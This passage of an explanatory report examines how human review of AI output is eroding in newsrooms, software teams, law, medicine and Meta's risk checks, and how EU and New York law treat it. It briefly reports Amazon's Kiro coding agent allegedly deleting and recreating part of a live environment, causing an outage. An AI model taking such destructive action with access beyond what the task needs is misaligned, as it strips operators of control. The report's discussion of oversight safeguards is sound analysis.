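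The same calculation implies that roughly 8,500 of the articles labelled human had a hallucinated claim, twice as many as in the AI group. The rate was only 5%, but about 169,000 articles were labelled human. The estimate is very uncertain because the sample included only five such faulty articles, but a newspaper that checked only its AI-generated articles could miss most of its errors.

None of these audits measures whether anyone reviewed the articles. Pangram looks for the style of a language model, so it would probably label AP's automated earnings stories as human because people wrote the templates, even though no editor reads most of those stories before publication. It would probably flag a Cleveland.com story that a chatbot drafted, even if a reporter and an editor had both checked every line. The hallucinated claims don't prove that review was missing either, because the physicians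 in Biro's experiment read their drafts and still sent most of the errors. To measure review, an auditor would need the newspapers' records of who opened each article, for how long, and what they changed, and newspapers don't normally publish those records.

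## What do laws require of the human reviewer?

Since August 2, 2026, the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, has required publishers to label text they generate or alter with AI if it informs the public on matters of public interest. Article 50(4) exempts text that has had human review or editorial control, provided a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it, though an outsider can seldom tell whether anyone reviewed an article. The Act doesn't force anyone to review an article, because a publisher can skip the review and add the label.

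The European Commission (2026), the EU's executive body, published guidelines on the rule in July. It interprets "public interest" broadly, to include politics, public health, consumer safety and economic or cultural developments that people might debate. CNET's explainers on savings accounts would probably fall under the rule. In one of the Commission's examples, a newspaper's website carries an AI summary of a human-written article about a town council's decision. The summary needs its own review to be exempt from labeling. The exemption also lapses if AI makes a substantive change after an editor has approved the text. A written version of the Washington Post's podcast summaries would therefore need a label, even though editors had approved the articles behind them.

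The rule doesn't cover a chatbot's news summary that only one user can see, because such a summary doesn't count as published. It would therefore probably not have covered Politico's Report-Builder, though it would have covered Politico's live summaries. The Act's definition of AI also excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so AP's automated earnings stories probably need no label, although no editor reads most of them before publication.

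A deepfake must be labelled even if a person has reviewed it. The Act defines deepfakes as AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble real people, places or events and falsely appear authentic. Works that are evidently artistic or satirical need only a discreet disclosure, and police can have an exemption, but news reports get neither. It makes sense to treat deepfakes differently from text, because a fact-checked AI-written paragraph can be true, while an editor's approval can't make an invented video of an arrest real. According to the law firm Reed Smith (2026), the Commission's reading of the definition can include a photorealistic portrait of a person who does not exist. A magazine that published portraits like those of Sports Illustrated's fake reviewers would probably have to label them in the EU today.

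### What counts as review?

The Commission defines human review as "the deliberate examination of the substance of the content" by people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement. At a minimum, reviewers must check the facts. The alternative is editorial control, where a responsible editor or editorial body has the power to approve, alter or reject the text on substantive grounds, and uses that power in practice.

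Under the guidelines, a spelling or grammar check, an automated review, a cursory approval, or the mere existence of an editorial policy is not enough. In one example, AI-generated articles still need a label after a second AI system reviews and edits them and a human editor gives them a superficial grammar check.

This standard is demanding enough that an editor who read CNET's compound interest explainer for sense and tone, without looking up how certificates of deposit work, would not have met it. But the Commission does not say how many facts a reviewer must check or how long the review must take. A reviewer can also examine a text deliberately and still miss an error, as most of Biro's physicians did. The exemption depends on the reviewer's effort rather than the result, which is probably unavoidable.

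Editorial control is the vaguer route. The Commission's example is a newspaper article under the control of the editor-in-chief. The editor-in-chief of a large newspaper can't read every article, so the example must allow some delegation. A publisher might argue that it also allows sampling, where an editor reads one article in ten and has the power to stop the rest. The guidelines don't explicitly rule this out, but they require the text itself to have been under control in practice, and an editor who never opened an article has not engaged with its substance.

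### What can a regulator ask to see?

In June 2026 the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice, drawn up by independent experts, which companies can sign to show that they comply. In *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, Munch (2026) explains that media companies that sign may claim the exemption by applying their existing editorial procedures and professional standards. Other signatories must adopt a policy for review before publication.

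The policy must give the name, role and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility. It must also outline the procedures and staff the company devotes to review. The Code explicitly does not require a record of the review of any individual text.

The Code's stated reason for caution is that it must not affect media freedom, editorial independence or the protection of sources. An official who could demand the editing history of every article might learn who had leaked a document, or use the power to harass a critical newspaper. Many European media companies already answer to press councils or broadcasting regulators. These are good reasons for caution, but existing procedures failed at Politiken and in several of the other cases in this report.

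The result is a strict definition of review with light requirements for proof. A policy alone does not earn the exemption, according to the guidelines, but a policy and a list of staff are most of what a signatory has to keep. A regulator could still learn something from them. Suppose the overview lists three reviewers on eight-hour shifts, and the site publishes 600 AI-drafted articles a day:

3 × 480 minutes ÷ 600 = 2.4 minutes

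That is not enough time to check the facts in most articles. The regulator could then ask for the publishing system's own logs, or ask a reviewer which source confirmed a particular figure.

The European Commission says that companies that don't sign the Code may receive more requests for information about their labelling and should, for instance, compare their own measures with the Code's. Regulators will concentrate on whether signatories follow the Code, and may reduce a fine if they do. Reed Smith points out that signing is not conclusive proof of compliance.

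National authorities do most of the enforcement, either on their own initiative or after a complaint. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain, which should help because outsiders have found most of the known errors. But a reader who sees no label can't tell whether the article was properly reviewed, wasn't reviewed at all, or involved no AI. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, expected much to depend on how authorities assess compliance in practice.

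Platforms and broadcasters are not responsible for labelling other people's AI content if they only distribute it and have no authority over the use of the AI. A newspaper that bought a supplement like *Heat Index* might argue that the duty likewise falls on the supplier or the freelancer, but this may fail because a newspaper chooses what it prints.

### Does the exemption encourage real review?

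The exemption rewards a publisher for reviewing AI text, but it gives almost the same reward to a publisher that only claims to have done so. The strength of each incentive depends on what a label costs the publisher. The invented publisher from earlier pays $10 to review an article and avoids $6 of its own losses from errors. In this example, a label would put off enough readers to cost it $3 or $5 an article, and an editor paid $40 an hour can approve an article after a 30-second glance, at a cost of 33 cents. The table compares each choice with labelling the article honestly and publishing it unreviewed.

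| Gain per article, before any fine | Label costs $3 | Label costs $5 |
|---|---|---|
| Real review | −$1 | $1 |
| Nominal review | $2.67 | $4.67 |

At $5, the exemption gets an honest publisher to review its articles, because review used to lose money and now pays. At $3, the honest publisher prefers the label. In both columns, a dishonest publisher does best with nominal review, which earns it $3.67 more per article than real review. Fines would have to cost it more than $3.67 per article on average to make real review the better choice.

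The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. If the invented publisher is small and earns $20 an article, the maximum fine is at most 3% of that, or 60 cents an article. Nominal review would remain its most profitable choice even if it paid the maximum fine every year.

This calculation omits that regulators may act more than once, that exposure can drive readers away, and that many editors check facts because they think it is their job. There is also a good reason to cap fines, since a €15 million fine would close most local newspapers. But fines alone are unlikely to make small publishers review content properly.

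If a law required the label whether or not anyone had reviewed the text, publishers could no longer avoid it by falsely claiming a review. Publishers that did review their text would have to label it too, so readers would see the same label on a Cleveland.com story that two people had checked and on one that nobody had read.

### Tests for decisions about people

European law sets stricter requirements for human oversight where software affects someone's job, loan or benefits. Article 14 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, but the high-risk list does not include news writing. Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.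 Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias.

A separate article requires the organisation using the system to appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For some uses of biometric identification, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but amendments to the Act postponed them to December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety rules already cover.

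Article 14, unlike Article 50(4), addresses whether the reviewer is able to find problems. Its requirement about automation bias is probably its least useful part, since even trained physicians did worse when given flawed advice. The power to stop the system matters more, and the Washington Post's podcast testers lacked it.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. A company can try to avoid this rule by having an employee click "approve", so European data protection authorities say in their guidelines that human involvement must be meaningful and not a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

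Courts have applied similar reasoning. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that humans had played little more than a symbolic role in Uber's deactivation of some drivers' accounts. Later that year the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The lender can't avoid the rule just by having an employee sign the refusal.

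The same questions would work for a newsroom: could the editor have stopped the article, and did they know the subject and have the source? Such requirements are easier to enforce in data protection because someone who loses a job or a loan knows it and has a strong reason to complain, while someone who reads a wrong interest rate in an unlabelled article may never find out that it was wrong.

### New York's FAIR News Act

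New York came close to requiring human review of AI news by law. The first version of the New York State Senate's *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* (2025) would have required a worker with authority to approve, deny or modify AI-generated content to review it before publication. This was stricter than the EU rule because reviewed content would still have needed a label. The bill would also have barred employers from using generative AI to cut jobs or hours. Every newsroom in the state would have gained some of the protection that Politico's journalists won in a union contract.

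Even so, the bill required only that the reviewer have authority. It did not mention knowledge, time or fact-checking, so an editor approving 400 stories a shift could have satisfied it.

The New York State Senate dropped the review requirement in its first round of amendments. The Assembly dropped it one round later, judging by the section headings in the New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A8962B* (2025). The legislature passed a bill without the requirement in June 2026, by 53 votes to 7 in the Senate and 130 to 1 in the Assembly, according to the Post-Journal's *FAIR News Act heads to Hochul for signature* (2026).

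Under the final text from the New York State Senate, news content "substantially" created by generative AI must carry a conspicuous label at the top, or a spoken one at the start of audio. Content eligible for copyright registration is exempt. The state attorney general can issue subpoenas and ask a court to order a stop to violations. The court can also impose a penalty of $1,000 for a first offence and $5,000 for each later one. If every unlabelled article counted as an offence, a site that published 52 in a day would owe up to $256,000.

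American copyright protects only what a person has created. Both this protection and the EU's exemption depend on human work, but copyright depends on how much of the expression is human, not on whether anyone checked the facts. The table applies both laws to an AI-drafted article about a town council.

| What the editor did | Label in the EU? | Label under New York's bill? |
|---|---|---|
| Checked every fact and changed nothing | No | Probably |
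| Rewrote it at length but checked no facts | Yes | Probably not |
| Published it unread | Yes | Yes |

For a reader worried about errors, New York has the first two rows the wrong way round.

Supporters argue that readers have a right to know how their news was made. According to the bill's findings, AI can produce work that seems professional to a lay observer but contains falsehoods or plagiarism. The Writers Guild of America East's *New York Legislature Passes Landmark Bill to Disclose AI-Generated News* (2026) presents the label as a way to restore trust in professional journalism. Unions representing workers at The New York Times, CBS News and other outlets backed an earlier, broader version, according to the New York State Assembly. Supporters can also point out that voluntary disclosure has largely failed, since very few of the flagged articles that Russell and colleagues sampled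 mentioned AI. The law would not stop an outlet from publishing anything or require it to show articles to an official in advance.

Critics object to the state having any say in how newsrooms work. The R Street Institute's *A Misguided Mandate to Regulate AI in the Newsroom* (2026), a commentary from a think tank that favours limited government, cites a 1974 Supreme Court precedent against government intrusion into the editorial process. In that case, the Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from political candidates they had criticised. A factual label imposes less on a newspaper than a politician's reply does, but it is still compulsory speech on the newspaper's own page. The bill also declares a government interest in preserving "human news work", which makes it harder to defend as a measure purely for readers.

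The New York State Broadcasters Association's *NY Legislative Update* objects that liability would depend on the tools used, not on accuracy, so a station could break the law with a story that was entirely true. A station could also be liable for a national report it had bought without knowing AI was involved. That is harsh on the station, but it would give outlets a reason to question their suppliers, a reason the Chicago Sun-Times evidently lacked. The broadcasters also worry that the attorney general could examine any newsroom to see whether a story needed a label, which is a serious concern for reporters investigating the state government.

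The broadcasters think the copyright exemption may leave the law with little practical effect, because nearly everything they air is eligible for copyright. R Street argues that newsrooms would face an unsettled legal question with every article, partly because "substantially" is undefined. It expects newsrooms to label everything to be safe or to stop using AI, with small outlets suffering most because they can't afford lawyers. Both predictions could come true, with large broadcasters ignoring the law while a two-person website labels a translation it has carefully checked. R Street's warning about orders against "continued publication" seems overstated, because the violation is the missing label, which an outlet could presumably add.

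The bill was still awaiting Governor Kathy Hochul's decision on November 4, according to *With Election in Rear View Mirror, Governor Hochul Must Decide the Fate* (2026), in which the public-interest group NYPIRG urged her to sign it. It would take effect 60 days after becoming law, so no newsroom would have to comply before January 2027.

On November 20 Hochul vetoed a different bill, which would have made AI platforms warn users that answers may be wrong. Campbell (2026) reports in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* that this bill had also passed almost unanimously, so a large majority does not guarantee a signature. Hochul called it "inflexible" and said it might conflict with free-speech protections because it would cover artistic work not meant to be factual. The FAIR News Act is narrower, but its definition of news media includes entertainment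 programming, and it directly regulates the press, which American free-speech law protects especially strongly.

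## Is human review also shrinking where mistakes cost more?

Publishers lose little by dropping human review because their errors mostly harm readers. But an online shop loses sales when its website breaks, and a lawyer or doctor who signs something false can lose a licence. Under the cost model, shops, lawyers and doctors should keep checking long after a publisher would have stopped. Some have, but others have skipped checks that would have taken a few minutes.

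### How much AI-written code does a second person read?

Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, a proposal that colleagues can read, question or reject before someone merges it into the shared code. Reviewers look for bugs, security holes and code that works but will be hard to maintain. They also learn how the program works, which helps when it breaks. Coding agents, AI systems that write and test software with little guidance, now submit pull requests too.

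In April 2026, Google said that AI generated 75% of its new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers approved this code (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, 2026). In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report for one of its models, concluded that parts of AI research were becoming automated but that humans remained involved. About 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, still needed a person to steer or contribute (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). This figure doesn't measure human review, because someone can steer an agent without reading its code, and an engineer may still have approved the other 12%.

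Public projects on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, leave better records. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests that agents had opened in fairly popular projects. They found no recorded review for 61% of them. AI alone reviewed 59% of the rest, so a person took part in reviewing only about 16% of the total.

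That looks like a collapse of human review, but the projects may never have had much of it. Duma and colleagues also compared agents' and people's pull requests within the same projects, and there the difference almost disappears:

| Who reviewed it | Opened by an agent | Opened by a person |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody on record | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| AI only | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| At least one person | 30.1% | 30.8% |

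In these projects, people were about as likely to look at an agent's work as at a colleague's. But about a quarter of their comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% of their comments on people's pull requests. Not all of the remaining comments were careful criticism either, because Duma and colleagues counted a bare "thanks" as human review.

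Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026), in *On Autopilot?*, found a far larger gap. Among merged pull requests that a person had opened after working with an AI, 79% had no comment or review from anyone except that person and AI bots. The figure was 19.8% for merged pull requests by people working without AI, and under 2% for those opened by bot accounts.

Some of that gap comes from the way Gao and colleagues counted. A developer who comments on a bot's pull request counts as an outside reviewer, but one who reads the same code and submits it under their own name does not. Gao and colleagues also suspect that people use AI mostly for easier jobs, which need less discussion. Still, AI-assisted changes were merged quickly even when they came from newcomers, whose work projects would normally want to check more closely. Among people who had written none of a project's existing code, AI-assisted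 changes took an average of about four hours to be merged, compared with 3.7 days for changes made without AI.

The trend over time is less discouraging. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of merged agent pull requests had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 the share had fallen close to the rate for people's own work, roughly 14%. Developers seem to have started treating agents' code more like anyone else's. But the paper also cites research by Yu and colleagues that followed individual reviewers and found that they approved more and commented less over time. Both could be true if more projects now require a review and each reviewer puts less into it.

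Agarwal and colleagues also found that for 40.1% of agent pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had set the agent to work, while 21.5% of people's pull requests had no independent reader. Agents' code gets more independent review than people's code if that developer counts as a reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. Counting the developer as the author seems better for judging safety. The developer can stop the change, so this is human review, but it is the kind CNET had, where an article's only checker was also its part-author and wanted it finished.

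When a second person reviews AI-written code, they seem to check it before approving it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds of human review than human-written code. The reviewers may have been more careful, or the code may have needed more fixing. Some problems still get through review. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) describes work by Rahman and Shihab, who found that developers changed agents' code less often after merging it than they changed people's code, but that the changes to agents' code were more often corrections.

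AI reviewers are not yet an obvious substitute. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) studied 3,109 pull requests by agents and found that projects merged 45% of those that only AI had reviewed and 68% of those that only people had. This alone doesn't prove that the AI reviews were poor, because a strict reviewer would also lower the merge rate. But the paper also examined 98 AI-reviewed pull requests that projects had closed without merging, and in most of them at least 70% of the AI's feedback was noise. Developers who get that many useless comments will probably start to ignore the useful ones.

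### Approving what an agent does

Coding agents also run commands that can delete files or change a live system. Many agents therefore ask for permission first. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of these requests.

Most requests are probably harmless, so a careful reviewer and a careless one would have much the same approval rate. After 50 sensible requests in a row, the low-prevalence effect probably also makes a dangerous one easier to miss. Anthropic responded by offering a mode in which a second AI system screens the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. This removes a lot of nominal review, but it also means that no person checks the decisions the second system gets wrong.

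Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed, which could be a better use of their attention as long as they can react before a harmful step is complete.

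### Amazon's outages

In December 2025, the tool that Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending went down. According to a Financial Times report cited by Tech Brew (2026), Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, caused a 13-hour outage by "deleting and then recreating" part of its environment. Amazon disputed this, blaming "user error — specifically misconfigured access controls", and said the problem affected one service in one of 39 regions (quoted in Slashdot, *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down*).

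The two explanations are compatible. An engineer may have given the agent more access than it needed, and the agent may then have used it. If so, code review would have been the wrong safeguard, because the damage came from an action the agent took. Narrower permissions would have prevented that action even without anyone monitoring the agent.

Amazon's shopping site had a second set of outages in early March 2026. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* describes several serious failures in a week, including one that stopped customers from checking out for six hours. According to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), a briefing note for an internal meeting described a "trend of incidents", listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors, and said that safeguards for new uses of AI were not fully established. Someone deleted the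 reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting, according to the Financial Times' account in Fortune (2026).

Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, reports that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible, wrote in an email that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a more senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes. Amazon told Rogelberg that it had no such requirement, and in its own statement it called reports of new approval rules "false". Amazon may have dropped the proposal, or the email may have described something narrower than the press understood. The case is therefore weak evidence that a large company restored human review after an accident, although it is often cited to show this.

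Amazon also says that none of the March incidents involved AI-written code. In the only one that involved AI, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon said it had updated its internal guidance. If Amazon's account is right, a colleague who checked the engineer's work against the wiki would have found that they matched. Politico's Report-Builder probably went wrong on Roe v. Wade in the same way.

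A required sign-off would also take time. Suppose each engineer on a team used to review five changes a week, spending half an hour on each, or two and a half hours in total. If agents let everyone submit four times as many changes, reviewing them with the same care would take ten hours, a quarter of the working week. If the engineers kept to two and a half hours, each change would get only seven and a half minutes, even though the team would still be following its rule that a person reviews every change.

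### Invented cases in court

A lawyer who signs a court filing vouches for it, and AI has not changed that duty. Checking that a cited case exists takes a minute or two in a legal database. Lawyers seldom needed to check this separately before, because they had found the case in the database. A chatbot supplies the citation without anyone opening the case, so the check disappears along with the search. MSN lost its check on headlines in much the same way when software took over rewriting them.

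Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about filings that relied on material AI had invented. It had 509 cases in early November 2025, according to The New York Times, and Charlotin was finding a few new ones a day. At two a day, the total would have reached about 1,300 by December 2026, and it could easily be higher. Many of the filings came from people without a lawyer, who have no professional duty to check and often no access to a good legal database. The count leaves out filings in which nobody noticed the invented material.

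The penalties have grown since 2023, when a New York judge imposed a $5,000 fine in the first well-known case, *Mata v. Avianca*. In September 2025 a California appeal court fined a lawyer $10,000 for an opening brief in which 21 of the 23 case quotations were fabricated. Two months earlier Anna Manasco, a federal judge in Alabama, had decided that fines were not deterring anyone. Manasco removed three lawyers from a case, reprimanded them publicly and referred them to the state bar, which can take away their licences.

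The threat of a fine should be more than enough to make checking worthwhile. At two minutes each, 23 quotations take 46 minutes to check, which costs $230 if the lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour. A $10,000 fine justifies that expense if the chance of receiving it is above 2.3%, even before counting harm to the client and the lawyer's reputation. Lawyers who skip the check probably believe the citations are real, rather than having weighed the risk and accepted it. A penalty won't correct that belief unless it also changes what they believe about the software.

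Courts have an additional check that newspapers lack, since an opposing lawyer is paid to find faults in every filing, but it is not completely reliable. In a California insurance dispute in 2025, Michael Wilner, a retired judge overseeing part of the case, found the authorities cited in a brief persuasive or at least intriguing. He looked them up to read more, and only then learned that some did not exist. He ordered the law firms involved to pay about $31,000.

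Judges have made the same mistake. In July 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew orders that contained serious errors. They later told the Senate Judiciary Committee's chairman that an intern in one office and a clerk in the other had used AI, that the drafts had gone out before the usual checks, and that they had since tightened their procedures. The errors were spotted by lawyers in the cases, who had a strong reason to read the orders closely. If an order had pleased both sides, an invented citation in it might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

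### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

No opposing lawyer checks the citations in an official report. In 2025 Australia's employment department published a review of the computer system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. It had paid the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000 for the review. Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher, noticed that the review cited academic works that did not exist, including a book credited to one of his colleagues on a subject outside that colleague's field.

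The corrected version, released in October, removed the false references and an invented quotation from a court judgment. It also disclosed that Deloitte had used a language model, which the first version had not mentioned. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said that the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed, but Rudge doubted that anyone could rely on recommendations with such a flawed basis.

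The department may be right, since consultants often reach their findings first and add the references later. But then the references would have supported nothing, and readers couldn't have known which parts of the report rested on real work. The case resembles that of the *Heat Index* supplement. Deloitte should have checked its own sources, and the department could have looked up a few before accepting the report, but a stranger who happened to know the field checked them instead. A partial refund gives Deloitte a reason to check next time, although the embarrassment probably hurt it much more.

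### Do doctors correct what AI drafts?

Doctors now sign a lot of text that software has drafted, including replies to patients and visit notes. In the experiment by Biro and colleagues described earlier, most physicians let planted errors through in their replies. Clinicians at Stanford were more selective in ordinary practice, using on average only about 20% of the drafts available to them (Garcia and colleagues, 2024, *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*).

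So the doctors were not sending every draft automatically. But a doctor can reject a draft for its tone without checking any of its facts, and the figure is weak evidence of how carefully they read the drafts they kept. The study also lasted only five weeks, soon after the tool was introduced, when people are probably most cautious.

The notes carry more risk because other doctors rely on them later. An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the note, which the doctor should correct before signing. Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation*, had clinicians compare 450 AI-written notes with transcripts of the consultations. They found 191 invented sentences, or 1.5% of the total. They judged 84 of these to be major, meaning that they could affect diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them.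 This comes to almost one major invention for every five notes:

84 ÷ 450 = 0.19

Some of the notes came from early versions of the instructions, and better instructions produced fewer errors, so a good commercial scribe may well do better. These are also errors in notes that nobody had yet reviewed. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac et al., 2025), a randomised trial of two commercial products, reports that physicians noticed clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally". That is reassuring about both the notes and the physicians' attention, but the physicians could report only the mistakes they noticed.

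A doctor correcting an AI scribe's note can check it against firsthand knowledge of the conversation, as a Cleveland.com reporter can when checking a draft. This advantage fades if the doctor signs 20 notes together at the end of the day. It also helps more with catching invented details than omissions, because nothing on the page reminds the doctor of a missing symptom. More careful checking reduces the time the scribe saves, and saving time is the main reason to buy one.

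None of this research shows that doctors check less than they did a few years ago. Before AI scribes, they wrote the notes themselves, often late and from memory, and those notes had errors and omissions too. A fair comparison would check signed AI-drafted notes and signed doctor-written notes against recordings.

### Meta's risk assessments

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is the clearest case of an organisation deciding to remove people from a safety check. Reviewers considered whether a planned product change could violate users' privacy, harm children or help false information spread, and developers generally needed their approval to launch it. Allyn and Bond reported for NPR in May 2025 that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these assessments (*Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks*).

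Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire about its project and usually receives an "instant decision" that lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team then confirms that it has met the requirements. A person reviews the project only in some cases, such as when it involves new kinds of risk or the team asks for a human review.

Meta defended itself by saying that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", keeping human expertise for "novel and complex issues", and auditing the automated decisions. The principle is sensible, because most changes to an app are tiny, and reviewing button colours leaves less attention for a feature that shows strangers a child's location. Applying the same rules to every project could also be fairer and more consistent than relying on whichever reviewer was free.

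But internal documents seen by Allyn and Bond showed that Meta was also considering automation for sensitive areas, including AI safety, risks to young people and violent content. The people who want to launch also answer the questionnaire themselves. They may answer honestly and still miss a danger, because spotting dangers was the reviewers' speciality. A former Meta executive told NPR that faster launches with less scrutiny meant higher risks. In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation and told staff that automation had reduced the need for manual reviews.

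It is too early to say that the plan has caused harm. No public incident has been clearly traced to an automated assessment, but outsiders would struggle to trace one because users can't tell whether a person or software approved a harmful feature. Meta could make its case much stronger by publishing how often its audits overturn automated decisions. A rate near zero would support the plan if the auditors had looked closely.

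Meta's settlements with the US Federal Trade Commission also require it to assess privacy risks before it changes its products. The assessments have continued because of that requirement, but it evidently did not guarantee that a person would carry out each one.

### How far does the comparison with publishing hold?

Software differs from publishing most in what a machine can check. A team can run thousands of automatic tests on a change within minutes and reject it if any test fails, but no comparable test can check whether a politician said the words in a quotation. A team with good tests can therefore leave some small changes unread for the same reason that AP could leave routine earnings stories unread. Like AP's trial, though, tests cover only the cases someone thought of. If an agent writes both the code and the tests, the same misunderstanding can end up in both.

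Liability works best where a named person signs the work and someone else has a reason to check it. Court filings meet both conditions, which is why so many invented citations have come to light. A doctor signs the clinical note, but usually nobody compares it with what the patient said. At Meta, the people harmed by a bad decision may never learn of it. The penalty is large in theory in all three settings, so how well liability works in practice depends mostly on how likely a mistake is to be discovered.

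The other big difference is how easily a mistake can be undone, and publishing mistakes aren't always easier to undo. Programmers can often restore yesterday's version of a program more completely than a newspaper can recall a false story that other sites have copied. But nobody can restore data that had no backup, or take back a drug that a patient has already received because of a wrong note. Checking a sample afterwards doesn't protect against such mistakes, so the check has to come before the action. An agent that works through hundreds of steps an hour puts the most pressure on these checks, because a person has to pick out the one dangerous request from the routine ones.

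## What keeps human review from eroding?

No single measure prevents every way human review can disappear. A log of approval times can reveal that an editor approves stories without reading them, but it doesn't help with a podcast app that never had an editor. Newsrooms seem to have barely tested these measures, so most of the evidence comes from airports, hospitals, factories and AI research.

### A gate that keeps a record

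A publishing gate already has to identify who approved an item. The same software can record which sources that person opened, what they changed and how long they took.

Approval times can expose nominal review. If an editor approves 600-word articles after 20 seconds each, a manager can see that the editor isn't reading them. A long approval time is much weaker evidence that someone checked the article carefully. Participants in Beck's experiment spent as long on the wrong figures as on the right ones, and an editor who takes five minutes to approve an article may have spent some of that time on something else. The gate can also require approval from the person named in the byline, which would deal with cases like Durbin's at Cleveland.com.

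Software should not be able to override a failed check on its own. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes this rule in a system that translates mathematics into a form computers can verify. An AI auditor makes simple fixes, but every edited statement goes through the mechanical check again. Only a human expert can approve a statement that fails, for instance because the original text had a misprint.

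Recording this is easy, but editors may reasonably object to being timed, and a list of the documents they opened could expose a confidential source. A newsroom could delete the detailed records after a few weeks and look mainly at team totals. It should not set a target for minutes per article, because editors would leave the page open until they met it.

### A written decision with an owner

Any cut in review should be documented, even if only in a single page. The document should name the content and software it covers, the evidence that review is unnecessary, the person who made the decision and the date it expires. If new products such as an AI podcast need the same document before launch, somebody has to ask who will check them while there is still time to add an editor.

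AP's 2014 announcement came close to this by publicly describing how AP would move from checking every story to spot checks. But a written record doesn't guarantee a good decision. The Washington Post released its podcasts despite a written review that included their failure rates. The owner of the decision therefore needs to be someone with editorial responsibility, such as the standards editor, rather than the team waiting to launch the product.

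The cost is delay, which matters most for small experiments. A newsroom could exempt tests that only its own staff can see.

### Limits on each reviewer, and more review where errors do more harm

Suppose checking an article takes 12 minutes and an editor can spend six hours of a shift checking articles. The gate should then send each editor at most 30 articles a shift. A site that publishes 600 a day would need 20 editors. At $320 a shift, they would cost $6,400 a day, or almost $11 an article. The limit does not make review affordable, but it forces the publisher to hire, publish less or openly decide to leave some articles unchecked.

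A limit on the number of items makes more sense than a rule about breaks. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) analysed how 360 experts had read the mammograms of more than a million women in England. Their cancer detection rate did not fall over 200 consecutive cases without a break of 20 minutes or more. The share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, mostly because they raised fewer false alarms. An airport trial cited in the paper compared 20-minute sessions with sessions of up to 60 minutes and found no difference in how many planted threats people detected.

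These reviewers were specialists who set their own pace and chose when to rest, which an editor with a queue of 400 stories cannot do. A Norwegian study of 610,104 women did find a small fall in detected cancers during long sessions, though the radiologists may have left harder cases until later. The evidence favours letting reviewers control their time rather than making them stop every half hour.

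Publishers that can't check everything can review content more closely when it could do more harm. *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* (2026) uses a cheap AI filter to set aside lower-priority web pages and a more thorough AI review for the rest. Before anyone makes a public claim about a page, a person has to check the quotation, its context, the medical or legal source and the counterargument, with a specialist where necessary. The paper audits pages that were already online, so it illustrates the design but doesn't prove that this kind of review prevents errors.

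A newsroom that grades stories by risk would fully check any story that accuses someone of a crime or tells readers how to take a medicine, and would check only a sample of routine soccer results. The grade should depend on what the story contains. AP graded by the size of the company it covered, which left Telaria with little protection. Grading also gives people who want to publish quickly a reason to call their work harmless, so someone else should regularly read a sample of the stories in the lowest grade.

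### Automatic checks on inputs

Computers can reliably enforce rules such as "adjust last year's share price for any split" and "never publish an unfilled field", which would have stopped the Netflix and Gannett errors. These rules block known faults even when nobody reads the output, but they don't replace a reviewer who has left.

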